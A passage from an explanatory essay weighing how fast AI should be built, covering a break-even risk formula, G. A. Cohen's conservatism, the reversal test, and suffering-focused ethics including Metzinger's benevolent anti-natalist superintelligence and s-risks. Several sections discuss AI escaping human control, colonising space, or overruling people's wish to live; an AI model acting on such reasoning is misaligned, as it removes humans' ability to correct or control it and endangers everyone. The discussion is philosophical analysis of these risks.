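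Narrow AI could make the research faster. AlphaFold, which does little besides predict the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize. But Amodei expects most of the gains to come from a "virtual biologist" that chooses problems, invents methods and directs experiments, and such an AI would be hard to call narrow. Yudkowsky and Soares also want people to keep well away from anything that brings superintelligence even slightly closer. A strict reading of that might rule out some medical AI, since better chips and training methods can help with both medicine and superintelligence.

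Rodriguez argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that people could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and still transform science and medicine with the ones they have. If she is right, the loss from a halt is what better models would have added. Nobody knows how large that loss is, but it is smaller than the loss from having no AI at all.

The most speculative suggestion is to preserve a person's brain after the heart stops, in the hope that doctors will one day be able to revive and heal them. Nobody has ever revived a person this way. The method would have to preserve whatever makes someone who they are, and an organisation would have to look after the brain until revival became possible. Most dying people also have no access to brain preservation.

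Yudkowsky and Soares say that brain preservation offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence. That is a low standard, since they think a rogue superintelligence would kill everyone. A dying person needs to compare the chance of revival with the chance that launching a superintelligence goes well and cures her in time. If the risk from launching is 95%, a 6% chance of revival is enough to make waiting better for her. If the risk is 20% and the cure would certainly reach her in time, she needs a chance of revival above 80%, which is hard to believe. Brain preservation therefore gives little comfort to anyone who doesn't already share their pessimism.

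They also point out that nobody has asked sick and dying people whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. Nobody has asked them whether they would accept a halt, either.

### If they agreed about the risk

Suppose Andreessen, Amodei, Yudkowsky and Soares all accepted that launching AI now carried a 10% risk of extinction and that another year of safety work would reduce it to 9%. If they cared only about the number of deaths, they should all wait, even if AI would immediately end all deaths. If the year would reduce the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point and AI would immediately end all deaths, they should all launch now. Caring about people who are dying now doesn't settle which speed is right, because both the cures and the catastrophe would affect those people.

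Yudkowsky and Soares partly acknowledge this. They distinguish people who don't believe superintelligence would kill everyone from people who accept that it probably would and go ahead anyway, which they call madness. Their dispute with Andreessen is therefore mainly about facts. Lifland and Amodei also disagree mainly about facts. Both want to make the risk very small, but they disagree about whether that takes a year or two or many years.

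Some differences in values would remain. Amodei finds the prospect of dictatorships armed with powerful AI almost unbearable, so he might accept some extra risk of extinction to prevent them from building it first, while someone who minds dictatorship less would not. Who builds it first hardly matters to Yudkowsky and Soares at present, because they think everyone would die either way. If they came to believe that democracies could build it with a 5% risk of extinction, they would have to decide how much political freedom is worth.

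## Keeping what already has value: G. A. Cohen and the reversal test

Andreessen, Amodei, Yudkowsky and Soares all want the future that a safe superintelligence might bring. G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher at Oxford, gave a reason to hesitate over such a future even if reaching it were safe. His *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when people could replace it with something more valuable. Applied to humanity, this is probably the strongest philosophical case for protecting the present human condition as such, because it doesn't require the present to be better than the alternatives. Catastrophe here means extinction or the permanent loss of human control, since human control may be one of the things worth keeping.

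One of Cohen's examples is All Souls, the Oxford college where he held a chair. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, explain that he would reject a reform that made the college better at promoting research but destroyed its identity. He could accept some change, as long as the college kept that identity.

### Caring about the thing as well as its value

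Someone who only wants the world to contain as much value as possible has no reason to keep a good thing when a better one could take its place. *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) quotes Cohen's reply that if you happily destroy a fine statue to make a slightly better one, you value only the beauty the first statue contains, not the statue itself.

Cohen distinguishes two ways of caring about the thing itself, which he calls particular valuing and personal valuing. Particular valuing means valuing something as the particular valuable thing it is, as with the statue. Personal valuing means valuing something because of its special relation to oneself. Pugh and colleagues give the example of a bride who keeps her wedding dress because she was married in it, although she could buy a finer one.

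Cohen's third idea is that people should accept some things as given instead of shaping everything to their own purposes. He imagines a man, already largely artificial, who looks over his body, including parts of his brain, and replaces each defective piece of flesh with a perfect artificial substitute. Cohen calls the scene ghastly, though Pugh and colleagues doubt that everyone would.

Cohen thought that both kinds of valuing apply to human beings, because humans are a particular valuable kind of creature and they are also us. He wouldn't want genetic engineers to remove all our bad traits, or even all our envy, partly because those traits are part of the whole that we cherish. Critics of human enhancement often struggle to explain why the traits evolution happened to produce deserve special respect. Cohen can answer that they deserve it because they exist. If evolution had made us very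 different, that other nature would have deserved the same respect.

Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that someone who wants the most value can explain many of these examples without a new theory of value, by counting historical significance as valuable. A new college would then lack the historical significance that the old one had. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) also denies that Cohen's own cases favour his view over ordinary views, but offers another case, "Mirrored Histories", that does favour it for anyone who shares his attitude.

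Nebel raises a different problem. The fact that a thing exists and has value isn't always enough reason to keep it. Nobody has a reason to keep a sandcastle for ever, for example, and someone enjoying a pleasant sensation has no reason to hold on to it if she could have a better one. A defender of the human condition therefore has to say which parts of it are worth keeping in the way that All Souls is.

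### A margin before any risk

Cohen's view adds a term to the break-even formula from the opening section. Suppose that success with AI would replace something valuable, such as human beings as they are or a world that people govern. Write M for the loss that a conservative sees in its disappearance, over and above any difference in how good the two worlds are. He suffers this loss in a catastrophe too, so going ahead yields

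(1 − p)G + pC − M.

Staying put yields S, so going ahead is better when

p < (G − S − M)/(G − C).

If the margin M is larger than the gain G − S, the right-hand side is negative, and he should refuse even a perfectly safe replacement.

Success might instead leave the valued thing in place, as when All Souls installed plumbing. The loss then happens only in a catastrophe, and the limit becomes (G − S)/(G − C + M). In the table, the present has a value of 80 and catastrophe has a value of 0.

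| Loss from replacement (M) | Success worth 100, replaces what exists | Success worth 100, keeps what exists | Success worth 1,000, replaces what exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 92% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 91% |
| 20 | 0% | 17% | 90% |
| 30 | refuse even if safe | 15% | 89% |

In the first case, a margin of 10 halves the acceptable risk. The margin makes far less difference if success would keep what the conservative cares about, so he needs to know what kind of success to expect before deciding how much risk to accept. In the last column, the margin hardly matters. Someone who believes Bostrom's figure of 1,400 more years of life would need an enormous M to refuse a large gamble on the basis of Cohen's argument.

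Cohen did not claim that M is enormous. He accepted that a large enough gain can justify replacing a valuable thing, though people should still regret the loss. Harry (2007) reports in *The Truth in Conservatism* that Cohen also declined to say how much weight his truth has against conflicting truths. The formula's new term, M, therefore has no agreed size. If Sass is right that the loss is just the historical value of the old thing, M belongs inside S, but the break-even risk is the same.

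The margin has less bearing on timing. Each year of delay lets the existing thing last another year, so the conservative loses less by waiting than other people do. But if M is larger than the gain, he objects to the replacement at any date, so he should want delay mainly if people could use the time to find a kind of success that keeps what he values.

### If humanity ended after your own death

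Cohen was concerned with things that already exist. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked how much their value to us depends on people who don't exist yet. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), where "afterlife" means the lives of other people after one's own death, he asks readers to imagine that they will live a long life and die peacefully, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death.

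Most people would be horrified, but perhaps only because their children and friends would die too soon. Scheffler rules out that explanation with a second thought experiment, borrowed from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Human beings have become infertile, so everyone alive lives out a normal life and humanity then dies out.

Scheffler conjectured that much of what people do would seem pointless to them if they knew that humanity would end. Someone seeking a cure for cancer might stop, since the cure would probably come too late for anyone. He suspected that scholars and artists would also lose heart, even though their work doesn't obviously depend on future readers. People live with confidence while knowing that they will die. If they couldn't do so while knowing that humanity will end, the survival of strangers matters more to them in one respect than their own.

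The infertility case involves no early deaths and no lost years of life, so it would count as no loss in Andreessen's and Bostrom's calculations. It strengthens the earlier objection that Bostrom left out people's wish for the world to go on after them, because it suggests that much of what they do while alive would lose its point if the world did not go on.

The cancer researcher wants her work to help someone, not merely to feel that it will, so a sudden extinction would defeat her aim even though nobody would be left to feel disheartened.

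Scheffler had no survey evidence of how people would react. Harry Frankfurt, in a reply in the same book, thought that things people care about for their own sake, such as friendship, would keep their value. Even if Scheffler is right, his thought experiments support protecting humanity's continuation, not its present condition. The researcher needs successors who can use a cure, but they needn't fall ill as often as we do or die at 80.

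### The reversal test

Twenty years before his paper on timing, Bostrom worked with the philosopher Toby Ord on a way to detect unjustified attachment to the present. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo.

They cite a study of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep what they had and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% preferred their own unreliable service and 5.8% preferred the reliable one. The two groups are unlikely to have simply had opposite tastes.

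Bostrom and Ord's main example is a safe, affordable way to make everyone more intelligent. Some people think this would do more harm than good, because cleverer people might get bored more easily or invent deadlier weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask these critics whether it would be good to make everyone slightly less intelligent instead, and hardly anyone would say yes.

The critics must therefore believe that human intelligence is now at a local optimum, a level from which a small change in either direction makes things worse. Few of the many levels at which intelligence could have settled can be local optima, so it would be quite a coincidence if humanity had landed on one. Bostrom and Ord think we should suspect status quo bias unless the critics can explain why it did.

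Sometimes there is a good reason to keep things as they are. Evolution has probably given people hearts of about the right size for their bodies. That explanation is weaker for intelligence, which evolved for life on the savanna, where a large brain used scarce food, and evolution selected for having descendants, not happiness. A change might also cost too much. The United States keeps its old units of measurement, although few people doubt that the metric system is better. Or a change might risk a large loss for a small gain. Bostrom and Ord reply that greater intelligence could also bring large benefits that nobody can foresee, as it did for our ancestors, and could protect people from other dangers.

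Their second test deals with these explanations together. In it, a poison that nobody can remove has got into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence enough to cancel the damage, and people sensibly take it.

Many years later the poison is about to disappear. If people do nothing, their brains will recover and the therapy will leave them more intelligent than they were before the accident. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd for them to put more poison in the water to stay as they are. Leaving the water clean has the same result as giving people the therapy when there had never been any poison. So if leaving it clean is good, there is a strong case that giving the therapy without the poison would have been good too.

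This double reversal test works because "the status quo" can mean either the present level of something or whatever happens if nobody intervenes, and in the story these differ. Anyone who thinks people should leave the water clean has already taken into account the risks of greater intelligence and the difficulty of adjusting to it.

### Attachment is not always bias

Someone who wants to slow AI easily passes the reversal test if the question is about speed, because she would welcome a change in one direction. Someone who thinks companies are now going at exactly the right pace has to explain why.

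The test has more force against someone who wants to halt AI at its present level but wouldn't give up the systems people already have. She would have to explain why the best level is the one that companies happened to reach in 2026. She might answer that later systems could escape human control and today's probably can't. That answer is based on danger rather than love of the world as it is. Bostrom and Ord would accept it if the expected harm outweighed the expected benefit.

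Cohen's defender can give another explanation: if All Souls is worth keeping for its own sake, the fellows lose something by replacing it, whether the new college is slightly better or slightly worse at research. Their reason to keep it doesn't depend on its research quality, so there is no coincidence to explain. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and about 90% declined to swap. Bostrom and Ord grant that the students may have become fond of what they had, and that this needn't be irrational. But they insist that an ethical judgement should be more than a report of what the judge happens to like.

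The problem with Cohen's explanation is that people can give it for almost any status quo. If there were a serious case for keeping human intelligence at its present level, people in the poisoned water example would have at least some reason to keep the poison, but hardly anyone would think they did. Any margin in favour of the present level must therefore be smaller than the benefit of a modest increase.

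The double reversal test might give a different result for government. Suppose a poison made people worse at governing themselves, and they handed their political decisions to an AI that governed exactly as well as they used to. Years later the poison clears. Many would say that the people should take the decisions back, even if the AI now governed slightly better than they would. Doing so would undo the original handover, so the test would give no case for handing power to an AI in the first place. Unlike the current average level of intelligence, human self-government may be worth keeping even when a slightly better alternative exists.

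Nebel also imagines that All Souls College has just admitted undergraduates, started hosting children's birthday parties and become a Christian rock record label, but could still change back. Someone biased towards the status quo would leave it as it is, while someone who loved All Souls would want it restored. Nebel uses the example against Cohen, whose principle, read literally, gives a reason to keep the record label and none to bring back the old college. That is a fault in Cohen's wording, but it doesn't make loyalty to the old college a bias.

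Broken attachments could also count among the harms of change. Quigley (2024) argues in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* that people become attached to valuable things in their lives, and that breaking those attachments is painful. People can count that pain without being biased, but it would mostly fall on those who remember the old world. Nebel describes Scheffler's view that people can be attached only to things they are acquainted with, and so never to a replacement that doesn't exist yet. If so, each generation will find it hard to love the world that comes next, and its grandchildren won't want to go back. Measured by this pain, M is large for people alive during the change but small compared with benefits that last for centuries. Cohen would say that losing something valuable is still a loss after everyone has forgotten it.

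### Ageing, death, work and self-government

Cohen gives reasons to keep what is valuable, so they don't apply to disease and poverty. In *Existential Conservatism*, McPherson defends the related attitude of starting from gratitude for what is good in the world before working out how to improve it. He adds that anyone who cherishes human life must oppose whatever threatens it. According to Pugh and colleagues, Cohen also held that justice always overrides the conservative bias. If poverty is unjust and superintelligence were the only way to end it, the wish to keep things as they are could not justify refusing to build it, and only its danger could.

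Cohen's remark about envy is harder to limit to its original case. If people should keep some bad traits because they belong to a valuable whole, someone could say the same of illness, which has shaped much human kindness and art. Pugh and colleagues describe a husband whose pathological envy is wrecking his marriage. After therapy fails, he takes a drug to reduce the envy, giving up part of his nature to keep something he values more. The same reasoning favours a cure for cancer, whatever cancer has contributed to human character.

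Ageing destroys things people value, including their memory, hearing and eventually themselves. Pugh and colleagues therefore think a drug to stop it would conserve what exists, much as masons replace worn stone on an old building. They also don't think a lifespan of about 70 years is special, since for most of history people lived less than 40 years on average.

The US President's Council on Bioethics faced the same problem. It worried about much longer lives, but it did not want to shorten present ones and said it did not regard the present average as ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the council thinks both longer and shorter lives would be worse, it needs to argue for that view. They concede in a footnote that the reversal test is less decisive for very large changes. A person can believe that living 81 years is better than 80, and 80 better than 79, and still think 1,400 would be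 worse than 80, if she thinks the best lifespan is somewhere between 80 and 1,400.

Scheffler gives a reason to think that lives could be too long. He argues in the same book that people value what they do partly because their time is limited, and that an endless life would lack the stages that give ours its shape. Unlike the full-cup view, his argument doesn't imply that the years after 70 are worthless. It is about never dying, and someone who lives for 1,400 years still has to choose what to do with that time.

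Cohen's view can even make delay look worse. On his view, each living person is a particular valuable thing that nobody can replace, so if 62 million people die in a year, the birth of as many babies doesn't make up for the loss. Pugh and colleagues suggest that conservatives have a reason to prefer extending existing lives to replacing those people with a new generation. Nebel goes further, because he thinks the reason to preserve valuable things is concern for their own good, and so applies to those for which life can go well or badly. Understood this way, Cohen's view protects living people but not civilisation as such. It then supports much the same concern for the old and sick that Bostrom used to argue for an earlier launch, and the same concern about killing everyone.

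A teacher or carpenter may value her work as part of who she is, and personal valuing then gives her a reason to keep doing it even if a machine would do it better. Someone who packs boxes to pay the rent may value only the wage, and Cohen gives him no reason to keep the job if he could have the income without it. Where such a reason exists, it is a reason to keep the activity available, which a society could do through shorter hours or support for crafts without slowing AI.

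Human self-government is the most promising candidate for Cohen's protection. People have a long history with their own institutions, and many value taking part in them apart from how good the resulting decisions are. A successful superintelligence could also take self-government away, even while curing every disease. (Whether it matters that the new rulers wouldn't be human is partly a question about preferring one's own species.) This puts self-government in the first column of the table, where the margin makes the most difference.

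### From keeping things to slowing AI

Speed itself could matter to a follower of Cohen. All Souls acquired new buildings, plumbing and electricity over the centuries and remained All Souls. Pugh and colleagues point out that these changes improved the college while respecting what was there, and that a glass tower in the main quad would not. A society may be able to absorb AI over a century and keep its courts, schools and elections recognisable, whereas the same systems might destroy them if they arrived within five years. This is a reason to slow down even if AI carries no risk of extinction, but only if people use the extra time to fit AI around what they value, because slow change can be destructive too.

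The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a similar attitude in *On green*, a 2024 essay from a series about AI. He takes the name from a colour wheel that sorts people by temperament. Green stands roughly for respect towards things people did not make and humility about controlling them. He contrasts it with "deep atheism", his term for a thorough mistrust of both nature and raw intelligence, which he associates with Yudkowsky.

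Carlsmith explores an outlook without saying how fast AI should be developed. Humility could support going slowly while people learn what they are dealing with, but accepting what one doesn't control might also mean accepting AI once it exists. Yudkowsky, Carlsmith's example of the opposite outlook, wants a worldwide halt, so a person's attitude to nature is a poor guide to how fast she wants AI to arrive.

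The Catholic Church has a much older account of human limits. In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. They argued that human intelligence belongs to a whole person with a body, relationships and a search for truth, and that AI should complement it, not replace it. They repeated Pope Francis's call for a ban on weapons that choose and kill their targets without human control, but they were calling for a ban on one use of AI, not for slower development of AI in general.

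Pope Leo XIV, Francis's successor, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, in May 2026. In *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), he writes that technology isn't "inherently evil" but is "never neutral", because it takes on the character of those who design, pay for, regulate and use it. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), he compares the AI race to the Tower of Babel, a dazzling achievement that concentrates power and reduces people to data. He signed the letter 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's encyclical on the rights of workers in the Industrial Revolution.

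The pope also asks who holds power over AI and how they use it (USCCB, *Pope urges humanity to build a civilization of love*, 2026). Slower development could still leave that power with a monopoly. His teaching supports slowing down where haste prevents governments and workers from having a say. A race between a few firms plausibly has that effect, but someone who disagreed could accept everything he says about human dignity and still want AI sooner.

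Pope Leo's account of dignity may even ease the fear that people will lose their worth when machines outperform them. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) quotes his conviction that human beings always transcend their achievements and "any possible technical simulation". If that is true, human worth does not depend on being more capable than machines. Someone who thinks human beings matter because they are the cleverest creatures on Earth has more reason to fear that superintelligence would diminish it.

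## If the present does more harm than good: suffering-focused ethics

Cohen's conservative wants to protect the world because it contains so much of value. Other philosophers think the suffering in it outweighs the good. Many of them hold suffering-focused views, which, according to Knutsson and Vinding, give "a foremost priority to the reduction of suffering", usually severe suffering rather than discomfort.

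Suffering-focused writers on AI mostly advise caution, even though someone who thinks the world is worse than nothing seems to have little reason to fear a reckless race to superintelligence. Catastrophe here means human extinction. A future with far more suffering than today needs a separate probability, because these writers usually think it would be worse than extinction.

### Why Benatar thinks existence is a harm

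David Benatar, the philosopher who would prefer a world without conscious life, thinks that coming into existence always harms the person who comes into existence. One of his arguments starts from four claims:

1. Pain is bad.
2. Pleasure is good.
3. A lack of pain is good, even if nobody exists to enjoy it.
4. A lack of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists who misses out on it.

Benatar compares a woman's ordinary life with her never having existed. If she lives, her pleasure is good and her pain is bad. If she never exists, the absence of her pain is good, but the absence of her pleasure is no loss to anyone. He concludes that never existing has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage, even if her life would have been blissful apart from a single headache.

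The asymmetry would explain why most people think a couple shouldn't conceive a child whose life would be constant agony, but few think a couple has a duty to conceive a child because the child would be happy.

Philosophy Now's *The Goodness of Existence* sets out the objection that coming into existence can't make a person worse off, because she can be worse off only in comparison with some other state she could be in, and nobody can be in a state of non-existence. Benatar answers that the absence of pain is good even when nobody exists to appreciate it.

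The step from "not bad" to "no disadvantage" is a bigger problem. Suppose a life contains ten units of pleasure and one of pain, so its value is nine. If never existing counts as one unit for the absent pain and zero for the absent pleasure, its value is one. Someone can therefore accept all four claims and still think this life is better than never existing. A defender of the asymmetry could reply that a person who never exists doesn't need pleasure, just as a person who never falls ill doesn't need a quick recovery. But that treats all pleasure as a remedy for something bad, which is hard to believe about music or falling in love.

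Even if the argument works, it is about starting lives. Someone who dies early misses pleasures she would have had, which the fourth claim counts as bad. Crooked Timber's *Better Never to Have Been* (2008) explains that Benatar sees a powerful moral reason to bring about human extinction, but only by permissible means, such as having no children. He rules out murder and forced abortion, and would presumably also rule out launching a machine that might kill everyone.

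Benatar's view could even favour slowing AI. A longtermist might call it a success if superintelligence filled other planets with happy people, but Benatar would say that each of those people was harmed by coming into existence.

### Negative utilitarianism and the end of the world

Ordinary utilitarians add up happiness and subtract suffering. Negative utilitarians, in the simplest version of the theory, count only suffering and want as little of it as possible. An empty world then gets the best possible score, 0, and any world with suffering in it scores lower.

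The usual objection, known as the world destruction argument, is that the theory would oblige anyone who could kill everyone to do so (Knutsson, 2019). Knutsson points out that people who make this objection often hold another form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. He denies that the objection gives them a reason to prefer their own theory, because an ordinary utilitarian who could replace humanity with slightly happier beings would also have to kill everyone.

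The problem with both theories is that they can justify any act that improves the total. According to Socrethics, a website on negative utilitarianism, some philosophers therefore add human rights as a limit on what people may do to reduce suffering. Their ethics then resembles the programme of a political party in a democracy. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) instead revises the theory so that it doesn't create a duty to end all sentient life.

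Someone with a milder version of this view might give happiness some weight but less than suffering, or think that no amount of happiness makes up for the worst suffering. They can think the present is good overall and still fear some futures much more than extinction.

### Counting the animals

Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally can still think civilisation does more harm than good if they count animals. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, about ten times as many as in the early 1960s, and most of them are chickens. Roughly 30 billion are alive at any time, nearly four for every person. Fish farms probably kill around 100 billion fish a year.

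A reader's comment under *A longtermist critique of “The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive”* describes how farmed chickens suffer. They live in severe confinement, or in crowded open sheds where they eat each other. Disease spreads among them, breeders have selected for traits that cause chronic pain, and some birds go into boiling water alive. The commenter blames indifference to the chickens' welfare, not a wish to hurt them.

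Whether this makes S negative depends on how much an animal's bad year counts against a human's good one. Suppose each of eight billion people has a year worth 1 unit, and there are 30 billion farmed land animals. The total is negative if the average animal's year is worse than −0.27 units. If 100 billion farmed fish also have equally bad lives, the threshold is −0.06 units.

Nobody knows which side of those figures is right. Scientists have good evidence that chickens feel pain, but not of how that pain compares with a person's. Conditions also vary. A cow that spends most of its time on grass may have a decent life, while a caged hen does not. Some people would give animals less weight even if they suffered just as intensely, because they think humans have a special moral status.

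Wild animals vastly outnumber farmed ones. If they count too, and most of their lives are bad, their suffering alone could make the world's total value negative. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* points out that someone who believes this and expects the suffering to continue might see the end of all life on Earth as an improvement. If only humans died out, farming would end, but wild animals would still suffer and no remaining species could help them. The same view can therefore be a reason to protect humanity.

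### A superintelligence that wants no more births

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who studies consciousness, has imagined a superintelligence that would agree with Benatar. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) supposes that this superintelligence fully respects our interests and the values we gave it, and that we recognise it as better than us at moral reasoning. It studies our minds and finds that living creatures almost never experience as much good as bad, and that suffering has an urgency which happiness lacks. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future conscious beings on Earth.

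People in the story can't see this because of what Metzinger calls "existence bias". Evolution has made us do almost anything to go on existing, whether or not it is good for us. He predicts that humanity would immediately declare war on the superintelligence.

Metzinger says that the scenario is "not a prediction" and does not estimate how likely it is. He uses it to show that anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong or bad to bring new people into existence, could conceivably come from a better moral thinker acting out of compassion. This differs from the usual fear of an AI with the wrong goals. He adds that anti-natalists generally want people to stop having children and do not call for killing existing people.

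He also admits that the premise about suffering might be false, or that people might make it false. Meditation, new drugs or changes to the brain could make our lives better, and the superintelligence might help. But he doubts that even a superintelligence could free wild animals from suffering.

Metzinger's charge of existence bias resembles Bostrom and Ord's charge of status quo bias, but they proposed a test that can sometimes distinguish bias from a good reason, and he has no equivalent. He hopes scientists will one day explain the mechanism behind our wish to exist. Even a complete explanation wouldn't show that the wish was a mistake, just as explaining how we evolved to dislike pain doesn't show that the dislike is a mistake.

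Gloor argues in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* that the outcome depends on what the builders mean by ethics. If the AI learned people's values from their choices, it could never find that their wish to live was a bias, because those choices would be its standard. It could instead work out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent, but there are many ways to do that, and they lead to different results. The builders would have to decide beforehand whether the AI may overrule the wish to go on living. Gloor also thinks that looking only at pleasure and pain leaves out people's goals and what gives their lives meaning.

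Metzinger does have a practical proposal that affects the speed of AI. He has long argued for a moratorium on creating artificial consciousness, because people could make huge numbers of copies of an artificial mind that suffers. The moratorium would apply even if AI carried no risk of extinction. Companies could still improve systems that feel nothing, but they would need a way to tell which systems those are. Metzinger also wants governments to fund research into whether someone could build a self-conscious AI that reliably doesn't suffer.

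### Worse than extinction

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue that superintelligence could either cause or help prevent suffering risks, or "s-risks", which are risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. They argue that these risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability. Both worked at the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk and studies how to reduce s-risks.

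Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes three kinds of suffering. Suffering can be a side effect of a large project, for example if an AI runs painful simulations of minds to learn from them. Someone can cause it on purpose, as a cruel ruler might by using AI to torment people. It can also arise naturally, for example if life on other planets contains the same misery as nature on Earth.

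These possibilities undermine the idea that someone with a negative S should accept any risk. Suppose the present is worth −10, success 100 and extinction 0, and that going ahead has a 20% chance of causing extinction. Add a probability q of a future worth −1,000. Going ahead then has an expected value of

(0.8 − q) × 100 + 0.2 × 0 − q × 1,000 = 80 − 1,100q.

This is better than −10 if q is below 90/1,100, or about 8%, so a q of one in ten is enough to make her refuse. If q were zero, she would prefer even certain extinction to the present.

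The limit also depends on what success would be like. The table keeps the value of the present at −10, the value of extinction at 0 and the probability of extinction at 20%.

| Value of success | Value of the worst future | Going ahead is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1,000 | 8.2% |
| 100 | −100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0 | −1,000 | 1% |
| −5 | −1,000 | 0.6% |
| −20 | −1,000 | never |

A simple negative utilitarian gives no value to happiness, so even a perfect future is worth only 0. Such a person, shown in the third row, should be much more cautious than someone who also values the happiness that AI could bring. In the last row, success means spreading civilisation along with its farms, which would be worse than the present even if q were zero.

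The second row shows a weakness in this reasoning. If the worst future is bad enough, the answer depends on whether q is above or below about one in a thousand, and nobody can estimate it that precisely. In *AAAI*, Beckers describes the view that the possibility of AI causing extreme human suffering deserves serious consideration, however unlikely it is, and observes that people have made the same argument about humanity causing extreme suffering to an AI. One can seriously consider such outcomes without letting them outweigh everything else, but the expected-value formula doesn't allow for this.

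Extinction might not be worth 0 either if the AI that caused it remained. Brian Tomasik, who helped found the Foundational Research Institute, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that an AI which escaped human control would probably colonise space and build its own workers, scientists and simulations, some of which might suffer. If this made extinction worth −100, the limit in the first row would fall from 8.2% to 6.4%.

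Tomasik tries to compare a future under such an AI with one under an AI inspired by human values. Humans have more empathy, so they might design gentler systems and experiments. But they are more sadistic than most AIs would be, and more likely to want simulated worlds full of conscious beings, such as violent video games with characters that can feel. He gives each consideration a made-up score, and the totals are about −210 for the uncontrolled AI and −228 for the human-inspired one, although he writes elsewhere in the essay that a first guess may favour the human-inspired AI. He says the analysis has "huge error bars", so the difference between the totals is not meaningful. On his numbers, though, keeping AI under human control, which is the usual goal, would do little by itself to reduce suffering.

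### Delay can lower one risk and raise another

A small fall in q during a delay is enough to justify the delay. Suppose the values in the first row are for one century. Postponing success by a year then loses about 1.1 units, a hundredth of the difference between −10 and 100. Cutting q by a tenth of a percentage point gains the same amount.

But safety work might raise q before lowering it. An AI with random goals, such as making paperclips, would have little reason to create anything like a human being. Tomasik worries more about an AI that almost shares our values. Its designers might want it to create many happy simulated people, but it might cut corners and create people with mental disorders who go mad in alien surroundings. If humans still controlled the AI, they could notice and stop it. He therefore thinks the danger may be greatest when safety research is good enough to give AI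 roughly human values but not good enough to keep humans in control.

Suppose a year of research cuts the probability of extinction from 20% to 15% but raises q from 1% to 2%. The total probability of disaster falls from 21% to 17%, but with the values in the first row, the expected value of going ahead also falls, from 69 to 63. Someone who tracked only the risk of extinction would wrongly conclude that the extra year had helped.

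This argument is about what people do with a delay, and Tomasik concludes from it that people should look for AI designs that would cause less suffering if they got out of control, such as AIs that wouldn't colonise space. He concedes that stopping an AI from colonising space may be as hard as controlling it fully. Many AI scientists might also dislike the aim, because they would want the AI to at least spread life and complexity through space if humans died out.

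### What suffering-focused writers recommend

Tomasik thinks slower progress towards human-level AI is probably "on balance beneficial". Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) similarly suggests that people who want to reduce suffering may wish to ease the AI arms race, because fast development could create extremely powerful tools before society has worked out how to use them well. If the race eased, developers would take fewer risks and have more time to plan how to avoid suffering in the AI's own computations.

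Tomasik nevertheless advises against lobbying to restrict AI developers or slow them down, at least in the short term. He would rather win them over to safety, and sees them as allies because most of them don't want an uncontrolled AI either. He also fears alarming the world's armed forces, which could multiply spending on unsafe AI by ten or even a hundred. He wrote most of this in 2014, when he thought human-level AI was perhaps 90 years away and saw no project likely to produce anything dangerous for a decade or two. Neither belief looks reliable in 2026. Several heads of AI companies have also said they want a slower pace, so asking for one no longer necessarily means opposing them.

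Vinding (2024), in *Thoughts on AI pause*, called it "highly uncertain" whether any realistic pause would do more good than harm, on almost all impartial values and not only suffering-focused ones. A pause could, for instance, let more groups catch up and build powerful AIs that come into conflict, and threats between them could cause extreme suffering. Even if a pause would help, working directly to prevent the worst AI outcomes might reduce suffering more. A commenter under *Why does any particular AI safety work reduce s-risks more* instead thinks the best option is a "Long Reflection", a long and watchful period of thought before humanity does anything irreversible. The commenter argues that this is true for suffering-focused people too, because we know so little about what would reduce suffering in the long run.

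These writers disagree less about forcing extinction on people who don't want it, which they tend to oppose. One reason is that people have rights, and even Benatar rules out murder. Another is that few people share these writers' values, so trying to cause extinction would unite everyone else against them, and people might stop listening to any argument for reducing suffering. A failed attempt could also leave the survivors in a crueller world.

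In *Reasons to be nice to other value systems*, Tomasik (2015) recommends helping groups with different values whenever this requires little sacrifice, unless they refuse to cooperate. He thinks this makes sense even for someone who doesn't care about those values. The same reasoning applies to AI. People who want a flourishing future and people who want less suffering could both support research that prevents the worst outcomes, which serves each side better than fighting over whether anyone should exist.

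Gloor applies this to the future after AI. He wants a plan that has broad support, involves comparatively little suffering, and includes safeguards so that a small mistake doesn't leave the world much worse than if nobody had aimed for utopia. Broad support "most probably rules out universal anti-natalism", he writes, but it leaves room for using technology to abolish suffering. He would even accept a little pain. If other people's utopia includes rock climbing, with its moments of fear and sore muscles, he thinks it would be extremely uncooperative to object.

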